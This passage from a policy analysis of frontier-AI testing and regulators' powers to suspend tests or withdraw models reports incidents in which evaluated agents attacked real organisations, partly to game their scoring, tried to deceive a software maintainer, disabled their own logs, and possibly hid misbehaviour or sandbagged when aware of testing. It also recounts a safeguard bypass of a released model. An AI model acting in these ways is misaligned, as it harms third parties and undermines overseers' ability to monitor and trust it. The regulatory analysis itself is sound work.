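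*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the results were unreliable. Declining was the honest choice, but a law that recognises only a pass or a fail would not allow it.

Evaluation awareness distorts tests of behaviour the most. A model that behaves well because it recognises an evaluation may pass and then behave worse in use. A model can also look worse than it is if it breaks rules because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. Capability tests are less affected because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, though it could deliberately underperform (researchers call this *sandbagging*).

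When METR studied GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and it was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator should therefore ask how the developer trained the model as well as how the model behaved. A clean record would be weak evidence of good behaviour if the developer had trained the model on its own chain of thought until the signs of misconduct disappeared.

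### When the test itself does harm

During three sets of evaluations in 2026, models acted against outside organisations. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with agents it believed it had isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, so the attack on a real company was partly an attempt to cheat. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

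On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that these evaluations dated back to April. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

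The third case involved a government body, AISI, which ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge with seven models in late July. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person in charge of approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

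Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they were pursuing their assigned task, and mistakes in some of the instructions had made it look impossible to complete within bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. It stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

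AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. The pause lasted about two months, which would use up most of a 90-day test. The harm and delay from such an accident are a good reason to include conditions for an immediate stop in the testing plan.

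On 16 October, three US federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Under these practices, organisations should give agents only the access they need, expect them to find weaknesses in the controls, and shut down misbehaving runs automatically. Before restarting after an incident, they should check that the new controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Evaluators need such agents to measure the most a model can do.

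Safer tests tend to be less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot attack a stranger's computer, but evaluators may learn less about what a real attacker could do with the agent. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling exactly which parts of the network an agent can reach. For the most capable models, the regulator should probably accept a somewhat less realistic test, because the capabilities that make the test worthwhile would also make an accident serious.

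These accidents are a poor argument for leaving models untested, because developers run their own evaluations anyway and the two companies' incidents happened without any regulator involved. The accidents do suggest that supervision should begin earlier. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, so a regulator that arrives just before release may have missed a dangerous period.

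### What a short test does well

Defenders of short tests can reply that the worst faults are often easy to find. Ten attempts were enough to show that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. GAO's investigators needed less than half a day per product. AISI's July runs revealed attempts to deceive real people, which AISI had never seen before, and such an alarming finding is not a reason to call a test useless.

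Whether a short test finds a fault depends on how often the fault occurs. In AISI's July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol acted out of bounds in 1 of 35 runs. If that is its true rate under those conditions, a test of 10 runs would have about a 25% chance of detecting the behaviour, and a test of 100 runs would have about a 94% chance. If the fault occurred only once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would have about a 1% chance of detecting it. A widely used agent would still produce that fault many times a day.

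Monitoring after release therefore complements a short test. The test catches common faults before the public encounters them, and monitoring can catch rare ones. A gradual release also helps, because monitoring can begin while few people have access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It published the full system card 13 days later. Thirteen days is long enough to find a fault that appears every day, but not one that appears only when an unusual customer uses the model.

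A short test combined with the power to suspend works well for faults that do limited damage each time, such as an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file. It works badly for faults that are disastrous the first time they occur, or that look like normal use. Someone who gets help with a weapon may do nothing visible to the developer for months. For dangers like these, the regulator has to rely mainly on what it can find before release.

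### How to read the result

The same result supports different conclusions depending on the kind of test:

| Test | A clean result shows | A bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model failed with these tools and this budget | The model has the ability, at least in conditions like the test's |
| Safeguards | These testers found no way through in the time they had | At least one way through exists |
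| Behaviour | The model behaved well, possibly because it recognised a test | The model can behave this way, though perhaps rarely in ordinary use |

How much a clean result should reassure officials depends on how likely the test is to detect a dangerous ability if the model has one. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has such an ability. If the test would detect the ability in 80% of the cases where it exists, a clean report reduces the chance to about 2%. If the model underperforms or the evaluators have too little time, the test might detect it in only 30% of those cases, and an identical clean report would reduce the chance only to about 7%.

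The regulator needs to estimate how likely the test is to find a dangerous fault. One way is to give the evaluators a model that someone else has secretly trained to have such a fault, and see whether they find it. Until the test has a record in such trials, a clean result is a good reason to let more people use a model under supervision, but weak grounds for ending that supervision.

A bad result is usually stronger evidence than a good one. It shows that a model can complete a dangerous task or that investigators can bypass a safeguard, but not how often harm would follow. MeriTalk reports that GAO acknowledged its trials were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the products. That evidence does not justify ranking the four companies, but it is reasonable to ask each of them for a repair. The retest after a repair should use new methods of attack,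 because a filter can block the method investigators used before and miss similar ones. A regulator's legal powers determine whether it can order the repair or stop the release.

Unclear results, like METR's three time horizons, need a category separate from pass and fail. Treating them as passes may benefit a developer whose model cheats or keeps remarking that it is in a test, while treating them all as failures could let the regulator keep a safe product off the market by testing it badly. A fairer rule would depend on the cause. If the model's behaviour spoiled the measurement, the developer should have to supply better evidence, such as its training records or a version that cheats less. If the tasks were too easy or the attempts too few, the regulator should repeat the work by a fixed date, and the product should stay at its current level of release in the meantime.

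## The duty to correct and the power to suspend

In a European Union sandbox, a bad test result can lead to a compulsory repair or the end of the test. One short paragraph of the AI Act provides for both and leaves much to the authority's judgement. That paragraph gives the authority no new power over the release of a model. For general-purpose models, the European Commission holds that power under other articles of the Act.

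### Article 57(11), step by step

Article 57(11) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act first preserves the authority's ordinary powers inside the sandbox, including any power to order a company to correct a product.

The special procedure starts when a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is identified during development or testing. The Act does not define "significant", but Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare but very severe harm can qualify. The paragraph does not mention property or public security, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so an authority could probably act if an agent emptied a company's bank account.

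Adequate mitigation must follow, but the paragraph does not specify who must provide it or by when. Only the developer can change the system, so the duty presumably falls on the developer, and the authority judges whether the change is adequate.

If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may suspend the test or the company's participation in the sandbox, temporarily or permanently. Suspending participation removes the company from the programme, and presumably ends its access to guidance and its protection against fines for what it does afterwards. The word "may" gives the authority discretion over both, even when the risk is serious and nobody knows how to reduce it.

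The authority may suspend a test only if no effective mitigation is possible. It makes more sense to read this condition as allowing suspension for as long as no available mitigation is effective, even if one will be ready later. Suppose a repair will take three weeks and the product is dangerous until then. If the authority could suspend only when no repair would ever work, it would have to let the test continue for those three weeks, and temporary suspension would have almost no use.

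The authority must inform the AI Office of the suspension. If the AI Office opens its own sandbox, it will hold the power to suspend there.

The paragraph ends with an instruction that authorities use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation in the Union. A developer facing suspension would certainly quote this instruction. It does not override the duty to mitigate, but it may make a hesitant official wait longer, as Canadian securities regulators did with crypto platforms.

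### The Commission's rules on suspension

The European Commission's 2025 draft of the common sandbox rules listed three situations in which an authority could conclude that no mitigation was possible: the developer had breached the conditions in the testing plan, the test had revealed a significant risk that nobody could effectively mitigate, or the developer had asked to stop and given reasons.

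Only the second of these necessarily involves danger. If a plan allows 2,000 users and the developer admits 2,100, the developer could fix this by closing 100 accounts, but the draft would have let the authority treat mitigation as impossible. The wording is odd, but the rule is useful because it lets the authority enforce the plan without arguing about risk. It is much easier to prove that logs are missing or that a user limit was exceeded than that a model is dangerous. The authority would still have to respond proportionately, and 100 extra accounts would hardly justify a permanent suspension.

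The adopted Regulation 2026/2487 replaced the draft in November 2026. Its recitals, as Europalov reproduces them, do not mention suspension, so they do not show whether the draft's two extra grounds were kept. In any case, the Commission could not use an implementing regulation to remove the power in Article 57(11). It is less certain whether the Commission could add grounds, and a developer suspended for a harmless breach might challenge the decision by arguing that it could not.

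In March 2026, the EDPS noted that the draft used "suspension" and "termination" inconsistently. The duty to inform the AI Office applied to "such a termination", which an authority might read as excluding a temporary halt. The EDPS wanted the rules to require notice of both temporary and permanent suspensions. Notice of temporary halts matters for frontier products because a four-day halt in one country may be the first sign of a fault that affects users everywhere.

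The EDPS also pointed out that an authority can suspend a test over a risk to fundamental rights without consulting the bodies that protect those rights. The Act lets these bodies request documents about high-risk systems but gives no explicit guidance on consulting them in a sandbox. The final recitals partly address this criticism by adding that authorities supervising fundamental rights should take part, as appropriate, when a project raises issues within their remit.

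On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU adopted a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general. It is broader than Article 57(11) because its procedures for ending experiments also cover those that merely fail. An authority should be able to end a test that can no longer produce the evidence it was set up to gather, without first finding a danger, because the test uses staff and a place that another company could have. Singapore's financial sandbox already allows this.

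Public evidence on how authorities use the power in Article 57(11) is lacking, which is unsurprising when so few sandboxes have opened.

### Powers over real-world tests

Article 76 of the AI Act adds powers over tests of high-risk systems with real users. It applies to tests under Article 60, whether or not they take place in a sandbox. If a market surveillance authority learns of a serious incident, or has other grounds to think the developer is not meeting the conditions for the test, it can suspend or end the test. It can also require the developer, or the business using the system, to change any aspect of the test.

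After a serious incident, Article 60 requires the developer to mitigate the problem immediately, without waiting for an order. If the developer cannot, it must either suspend the test until the problem is mitigated or end the test.

Article 76 is better drafted than Article 57(11) in two ways. It expressly lets the authority change a test without stopping it, for example by requiring a person to approve each decision. It also requires the authority to state its grounds and tell the developer how to challenge the decision. But each authority's order covers only its own territory. If a recruitment program being tested in Spain and Portugal harms applicants, the Spanish authority can stop only the Spanish part of the test. It must send its reasons to the Portuguese authority, which then decides for itself.

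### Three different things to stop

A regulator may want to stop a test, bar a release or withdraw a model that people already use. EU law gives these powers to different bodies.

| What stops | Main EU rule | Who decides | Cost if the order is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test in a sandbox | Article 57(11) | The authority running the sandbox | Usually some weeks of delay |
| A real-world test of a high-risk system | Article 76 | The national market surveillance authority | Usually some weeks of delay |
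| The release of a general-purpose model | Article 93 and urgent interim measures | The Commission | Lost sales, and benefits that reach users late |
| The use of a released general-purpose model | Article 93 | The Commission | Customers' products stop working |

If an authority suspends the sandbox test of a general-purpose assistant that is not a high-risk system, the developer can still leave the sandbox and launch the assistant. The authority would then have to use its ordinary powers over products on the market. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, Article 79 lets the authority require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. But this stops only the product, and other companies can continue to build on the same model.

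Withdrawing a product stops its further supply, while recalling it means taking back or disabling the copies people already have. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both by refusing requests. If it has published the weights, it can withdraw the model but can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

### How the Commission can stop a model

The Commission usually begins by requesting documents. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents do not show whether the developer is meeting its obligations. It may also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risk*, a risk that comes from the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act provides for such investigations especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The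 AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board before an evaluation, and it may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company before asking for access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the model's internal state while using it, and may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is a large improvement, at least in theory, because earlier evaluators such as METR depended on what a developer chose to share.

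The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation. The developer then cannot learn the test questions and train the model to answer them. But without logs, the developer may find it harder to check a result it disputes.

Article 93 lets the Commission act on its findings by requesting that a developer comply with its obligations, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

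The Commission may request mitigation of a systemic risk only when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the wording attaches no such condition to the harsher measures of restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission still has to show that the measure is necessary and appropriate, and it would be unwise to withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request mitigation.

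These measures are called requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. If keeping a model off the market cost it $25 million a week, a six-month stop would cost $650 million, so defying the Commission could in principle be cheaper than obeying. A company that did so would risk further fines, lawsuits and a hostile regulator, and few would try. But the profits from a leading model could grow faster than the fine, so a law meant to stop catastrophic harm should not rely on a fine capped at a fixed percentage of turnover.

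### Blocking a release in an emergency

Regulation 2026/1755 entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can do so only if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects makes the matter urgent. The measures can include preventing a model from reaching the market.

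The Commission needs a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before anyone has examined the developer's full defence. Danger alone is not enough, but developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, which makes the requirement easier to meet. If a company is about to release a model that gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon, and has done little about it, the danger itself is good evidence of a breach. The requirement is harder to meet if the developer has taken every reasonable precaution and the model is still too dangerous.

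A developer with billions at stake would probably challenge the power itself in court. The Commission based the regulation on provisions that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban on release looks more like a new power than a procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only provides for emergencies, which seems reasonable.

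A developer could also argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate a model still in development, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This argument would be weak a week before a planned launch, since the interim measures expressly cover preventing a launch. It would be stronger for a model that a company uses only in its own research, even though an agent can break out of a developer's computers long before any launch.

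The Commission has been able to enforce Articles 92 and 93 since 2 August 2026. By early December it did not appear to have publicly used them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may have settled some concerns privately through dialogue, which the Act encourages. Four months is also a short time for a new enforcement system, so the lack of public cases is poor evidence of either restraint or weakness.

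### The clinical hold

Drug regulation offers a more detailed set of rules for stopping a test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a *clinical hold* on a drug trial, which delays its start or halts it while it is running. Section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations gives the grounds for a hold on an early trial:

- The trial exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
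- The doctors running it are not qualified.
- The brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The company has not supplied enough information for the FDA to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial excludes patients who could have children because the drug might harm reproduction.

For later and larger trials, the FDA can also order a hold because the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives.

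A company may start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. When the FDA sees a problem, it first tries to resolve it with the company, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose a hold by telephone and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. During a hold, the company cannot recruit new participants, and people already taking the drug must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can also order a *partial hold*, for example on the highest dose.

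To get the hold lifted, the company must respond to every problem the FDA has raised. After receiving a complete response, the FDA has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it will not. The trial stays stopped until the FDA gives permission. If all the trials under one application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

A hold applies only to trials. In July 2025 the FDA placed holds on trials of several of Sarepta Therapeutics' experimental gene therapies, after three patients treated with the company's gene therapies had died. The holds didn't need anyone's consent. The FDA could have started formal proceedings against Elevidys, an approved treatment, but it first asked Sarepta to stop shipping it. Sarepta refused at first and agreed three days later. A regulator of AI would also find it easier to act before customers depend on the product.

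### What risk is enough, and who must prove it

Insufficient information is probably the most useful ground for a clinical hold. If a company has not provided the data needed to judge a drug's safety, the FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Article 57(11) has no equivalent, although an authority could require the data in the testing plan and treat a refusal as a breach. A frontier regulator needs such a ground because tests often give unclear results. Without it, handing over poor records would make a developer harder to stop.

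The proof a regulator should need depends on what it wants to stop. Suppose a fault could cause $10 billion of damage and an order would prevent it. If stopping a test costs $5 million, the order is worthwhile when the chance of the damage is above 1 in 2,000. If barring a release costs $200 million, the chance must be above 1 in 50. If withdrawing a released model costs its customers and developer $2 billion, the chance must be above 1 in 5. The possible damage usually grows as more people use a model, which lowers the last two thresholds. But the costs grow too, and evidence that justifies stopping a test can still be too weak to justify withdrawing a model.

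These calculations need estimates that nobody can make precisely. A law could instead let a regulator stop a test on reasonable suspicion, bar a release when the developer has not shown that its mitigation works, and withdraw a model only when the regulator can show a serious danger. The burden of proof would fall more on the developer before release, when it has most of the evidence and stopping does relatively little harm, and more on the regulator afterwards, when a mistake would hurt many customers.

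Nobody can prove a model safe, as developers will point out, so a regulator that demanded proof would never clear anything. It should instead demand evidence about specific dangers, such as whether the safeguards withstand a skilled attacker for a set number of hours. Similarly, before a drug trial, the FDA requires enough information to judge that the risks are reasonable, not proof that there are none.

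### How quickly an order takes effect

An order to stop an AI test should take effect at least as quickly as an FDA order given by telephone. In the hypothetical 90-day test of a computer-using agent, each day of delay would allow the agent to carry out up to 20,000 more tasks.

EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a regulator orders a measure against it, and the AI Act extends this protection to developers of general-purpose models. In that test, ten working days, or two weeks, would allow up to 280,000 tasks. In urgent cases, the regulator can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Fines take longer, because the European Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. That delay is reasonable for a fine, which can still be collected three weeks later.

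Suspending an agent too abruptly can do damage. The FDA may let patients continue a drug when stopping it would hurt them, and a regulator should take similar care with an agent that is halfway through moving a hospital's appointment records. The suspension order should ban new tasks immediately and let a person finish or reverse the ones under way. If the agent is attacking another computer, however, the developer should cut it off at once and deal with unfinished work later.

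### How long it lasts and who can lift it

Article 57(11) allows both temporary and permanent suspension but sets no maximum length for a temporary one. Regulation 2026/1755 does not limit the length of its interim measures either. EU competition law is stricter, because the Commission must set a period for interim measures and renew them if they are still needed.

An automatic expiry date on a suspension protects developers from a regulator that forgets about them, but it would also let a dangerous model back into use if the regulator missed a deadline. The FDA's approach is better for severe risks. The trial stays stopped, and the agency must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response from the company. The weakness is that the 30 days do not begin while the FDA considers the response incomplete. An AI law could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to list anything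 missing within three working days.

Thirty days would also be too long for a small repair in a 90-day test. A regulator could respond within five working days when the developer has fixed one known fault and the retest is simple, and keep the 30 days for a newly discovered dangerous capability. In both cases, the regulator should tell the developer at the start which tests the repair must pass, because adding a new demand after each repair can make a temporary suspension permanent without the regulator having to justify a permanent one.

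A developer also needs someone outside the regulator's testing team to hear its objections. A company that disagrees with a clinical hold can ask more senior FDA officials to reconsider it. In Europe, the final sandbox recitals describe appeals against admission decisions, including the rights to be heard, to see the file and to receive reasons. They do not describe appeals against suspensions, but general principles of administrative law should give a suspended participant similar rights. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, though a challenged decision normally stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

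Courts are good at checking whether a regulator followed the law and heard both sides, but they are less suited to deciding within a week whether an AI agent deliberately avoided its monitor. A small technical panel, independent of both the regulator and the developer, could review the evidence quickly and leave the legal questions to the court. Its members would need to have no recent contracts with any frontier developer, which would rule out many of the people who know the subject best.

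### A danger that appears only with safeguards removed

Suppose evaluators switch off a model's safeguards and find that it can give expert help with making a dangerous virus. The version that customers will use refuses these requests. The developer says that nobody outside the evaluation will ever use the version without safeguards, so there is nothing to correct.

The developer is partly right. A sandbox tests a system, including its safeguards, and a working safeguard is a mitigation. Stopping a test with 200 vetted users just because the underlying model has a dangerous ability would be excessive. But the finding makes the safeguards much more important. The regulator should have skilled people attack them, and should also ask how the developer would prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

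If the attackers find a way through the safeguards, the regulator should suspend access until the developer has closed it and the product has passed a new round of attacks. If they find none, the test can continue with the same users, and a limited release may be reasonable. But if the weights were published, anyone could remove the safeguards, so they would no longer be an effective mitigation. The Commission would therefore have a strong case for using Article 93 to prevent publication.

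### A mitigation that works in most attempts

Suppose a new filter blocks 95% of the harmful actions it is meant to stop. Whether that is "effective" under Article 57(11) depends on how the harm occurs.

If the harm is accidental, a filter that stops 95% of cases may be enough. An agent that carries out 20,000 tasks a day and sends a message to the wrong person once in 10,000 tasks would make two such mistakes a day. The filter would reduce this to about one every ten days. For most messages, the test could continue while someone told the people affected and corrected the mistake.

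An attacker who fails can try again, so the developer's figure of 95% is incomplete without the number of attempts the product allows. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after three attempts would cut that to about 14%, as long as the attacker cannot open another account. The same filter might therefore be adequate for vetted users but nearly useless for anonymous ones.

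The testing plan should define success by the harm that remains. It might allow one misdirected message a week. For help with a biological weapon, it might require that no attacker succeed in 1,000 hours of serious effort, and that new attackers repeat the test after each major repair. If the filter protects all but one function of the product, the regulator can suspend only that function, as the FDA does with a partial hold.

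### A finding the developer disputes

Suppose the regulator's evaluators report that an agent switched off its own logs in 3 of 40 attempts. The developer replies that the instructions were faulty and led the agent to treat the logs as part of the exercise. This reply is worth considering, because AISI found mistakes in some of its own instructions after its July accident.

The regulator should stop the agent from acting alone while the two sides investigate. This would do little harm, and the alternative is to leave an agent running that may be able to hide what it does. An independent evaluator should then correct the instructions and repeat the test on the same version of the model. If the true rate were still 3 in 40, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no cases in another 40 attempts. A repeat with no cases would therefore be good evidence for the developer's explanation,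 though it would not prove that the agent never switches off its logs. If the behaviour appears again, the developer should have to fix it before the agent is allowed to act alone again.

The developer must be able to see enough evidence to answer. The rules for the European Commission offer a workable model, at least where a fine is at stake. Once the developer has received the preliminary findings, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the full file under strict confidentiality terms. A regulator could give these experts the disputed test without letting the developer's engineers train the next model on it. The developer can also object that a Commission-appointed evaluator lacks independence, and the Commission must consider the evaluator's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

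If the release date arrives before the two sides agree, the developer could launch the version that cannot act alone. To hold back the fully autonomous version, the Commission would need grounds for interim measures or a justified request under Article 93. Three disputed attempts out of 40 might not be enough if the worst result were a few lost files. If the agent could use the hidden time to attack other computers, the case for waiting a few more weeks would be much stronger, even with the dispute unresolved.

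## Review before release and powers to stop a model in the United States

Unlike the European Commission, American regulators have no statutory power to restrict or withdraw a frontier model, and the federal programme for reviewing models before release is voluntary. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used an export-control law to force Anthropic to switch off two models for nearly three weeks.

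### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a review for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models pass it. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the review if it were poor at hacking.

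A developer cannot tell from public documents whether the order covers its model, but it can ask the government. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could then fix its weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

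The 30 days come before the partners get access, so the public may wait longer than that. The order sets 30 days as a maximum but sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, which counts the cut as a minor win for the technology industry. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing cyber tests, but not to build harder ones.

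The order does not name the body that tests the model, and it gives that body no power to block a release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the framework in consultation with the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance". That limit does not affect the government's other legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

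### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

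Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and that Commerce had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce cited two legal grounds in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

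Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get its models, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this. The restrictions applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

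### Whether the order was lawful

Export law is a poor fit for a chatbot such as Fable 5, because customers receive answers while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on this advice ever since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

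The letter also went well beyond the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence in a list of countries. The letter required a licence for foreign nationals everywhere, including civilians from countries such as Canada.

Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is reasonable, but it is weaker if distillation is cheap, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do it.

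Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter was public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. He suggested that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. The published letter did not use this theory, because it targeted the models rather than particular answers.

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all. If it didn't, Anthropic cut off all its users to obey an order that did not require it. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that reading on a Friday evening, so a vague order with severe penalties can stop more than the law allows.

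Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

### The evidence, and two accounts of it

The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials had good reason to take this seriously, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the same abilities.

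Anthropic replied that the technique had not unlocked those abilities. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is accurate, suspending Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could get the same help from other models. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. They also covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so they do not show what else the technique might have unlocked.

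David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He described the export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

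Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, gives a different account. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

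That argument is partly persuasive. Government auditors had got past the safeguards of four leading products, so a rule against any bypass would have taken all four off the market. But officials still had reason to act on narrow bypasses, since one may lead to another. They could have asked for a repair by a certain date and kept the option of a shutdown. According to Sacks, they did ask for a repair. It is unclear whether they gave Anthropic enough detail to act on the request, and the two accounts could both be partly true.

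### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access resumed the next day.

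In between, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding would weaken the government's case, because the government had considered the old safeguards too weak, but the only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

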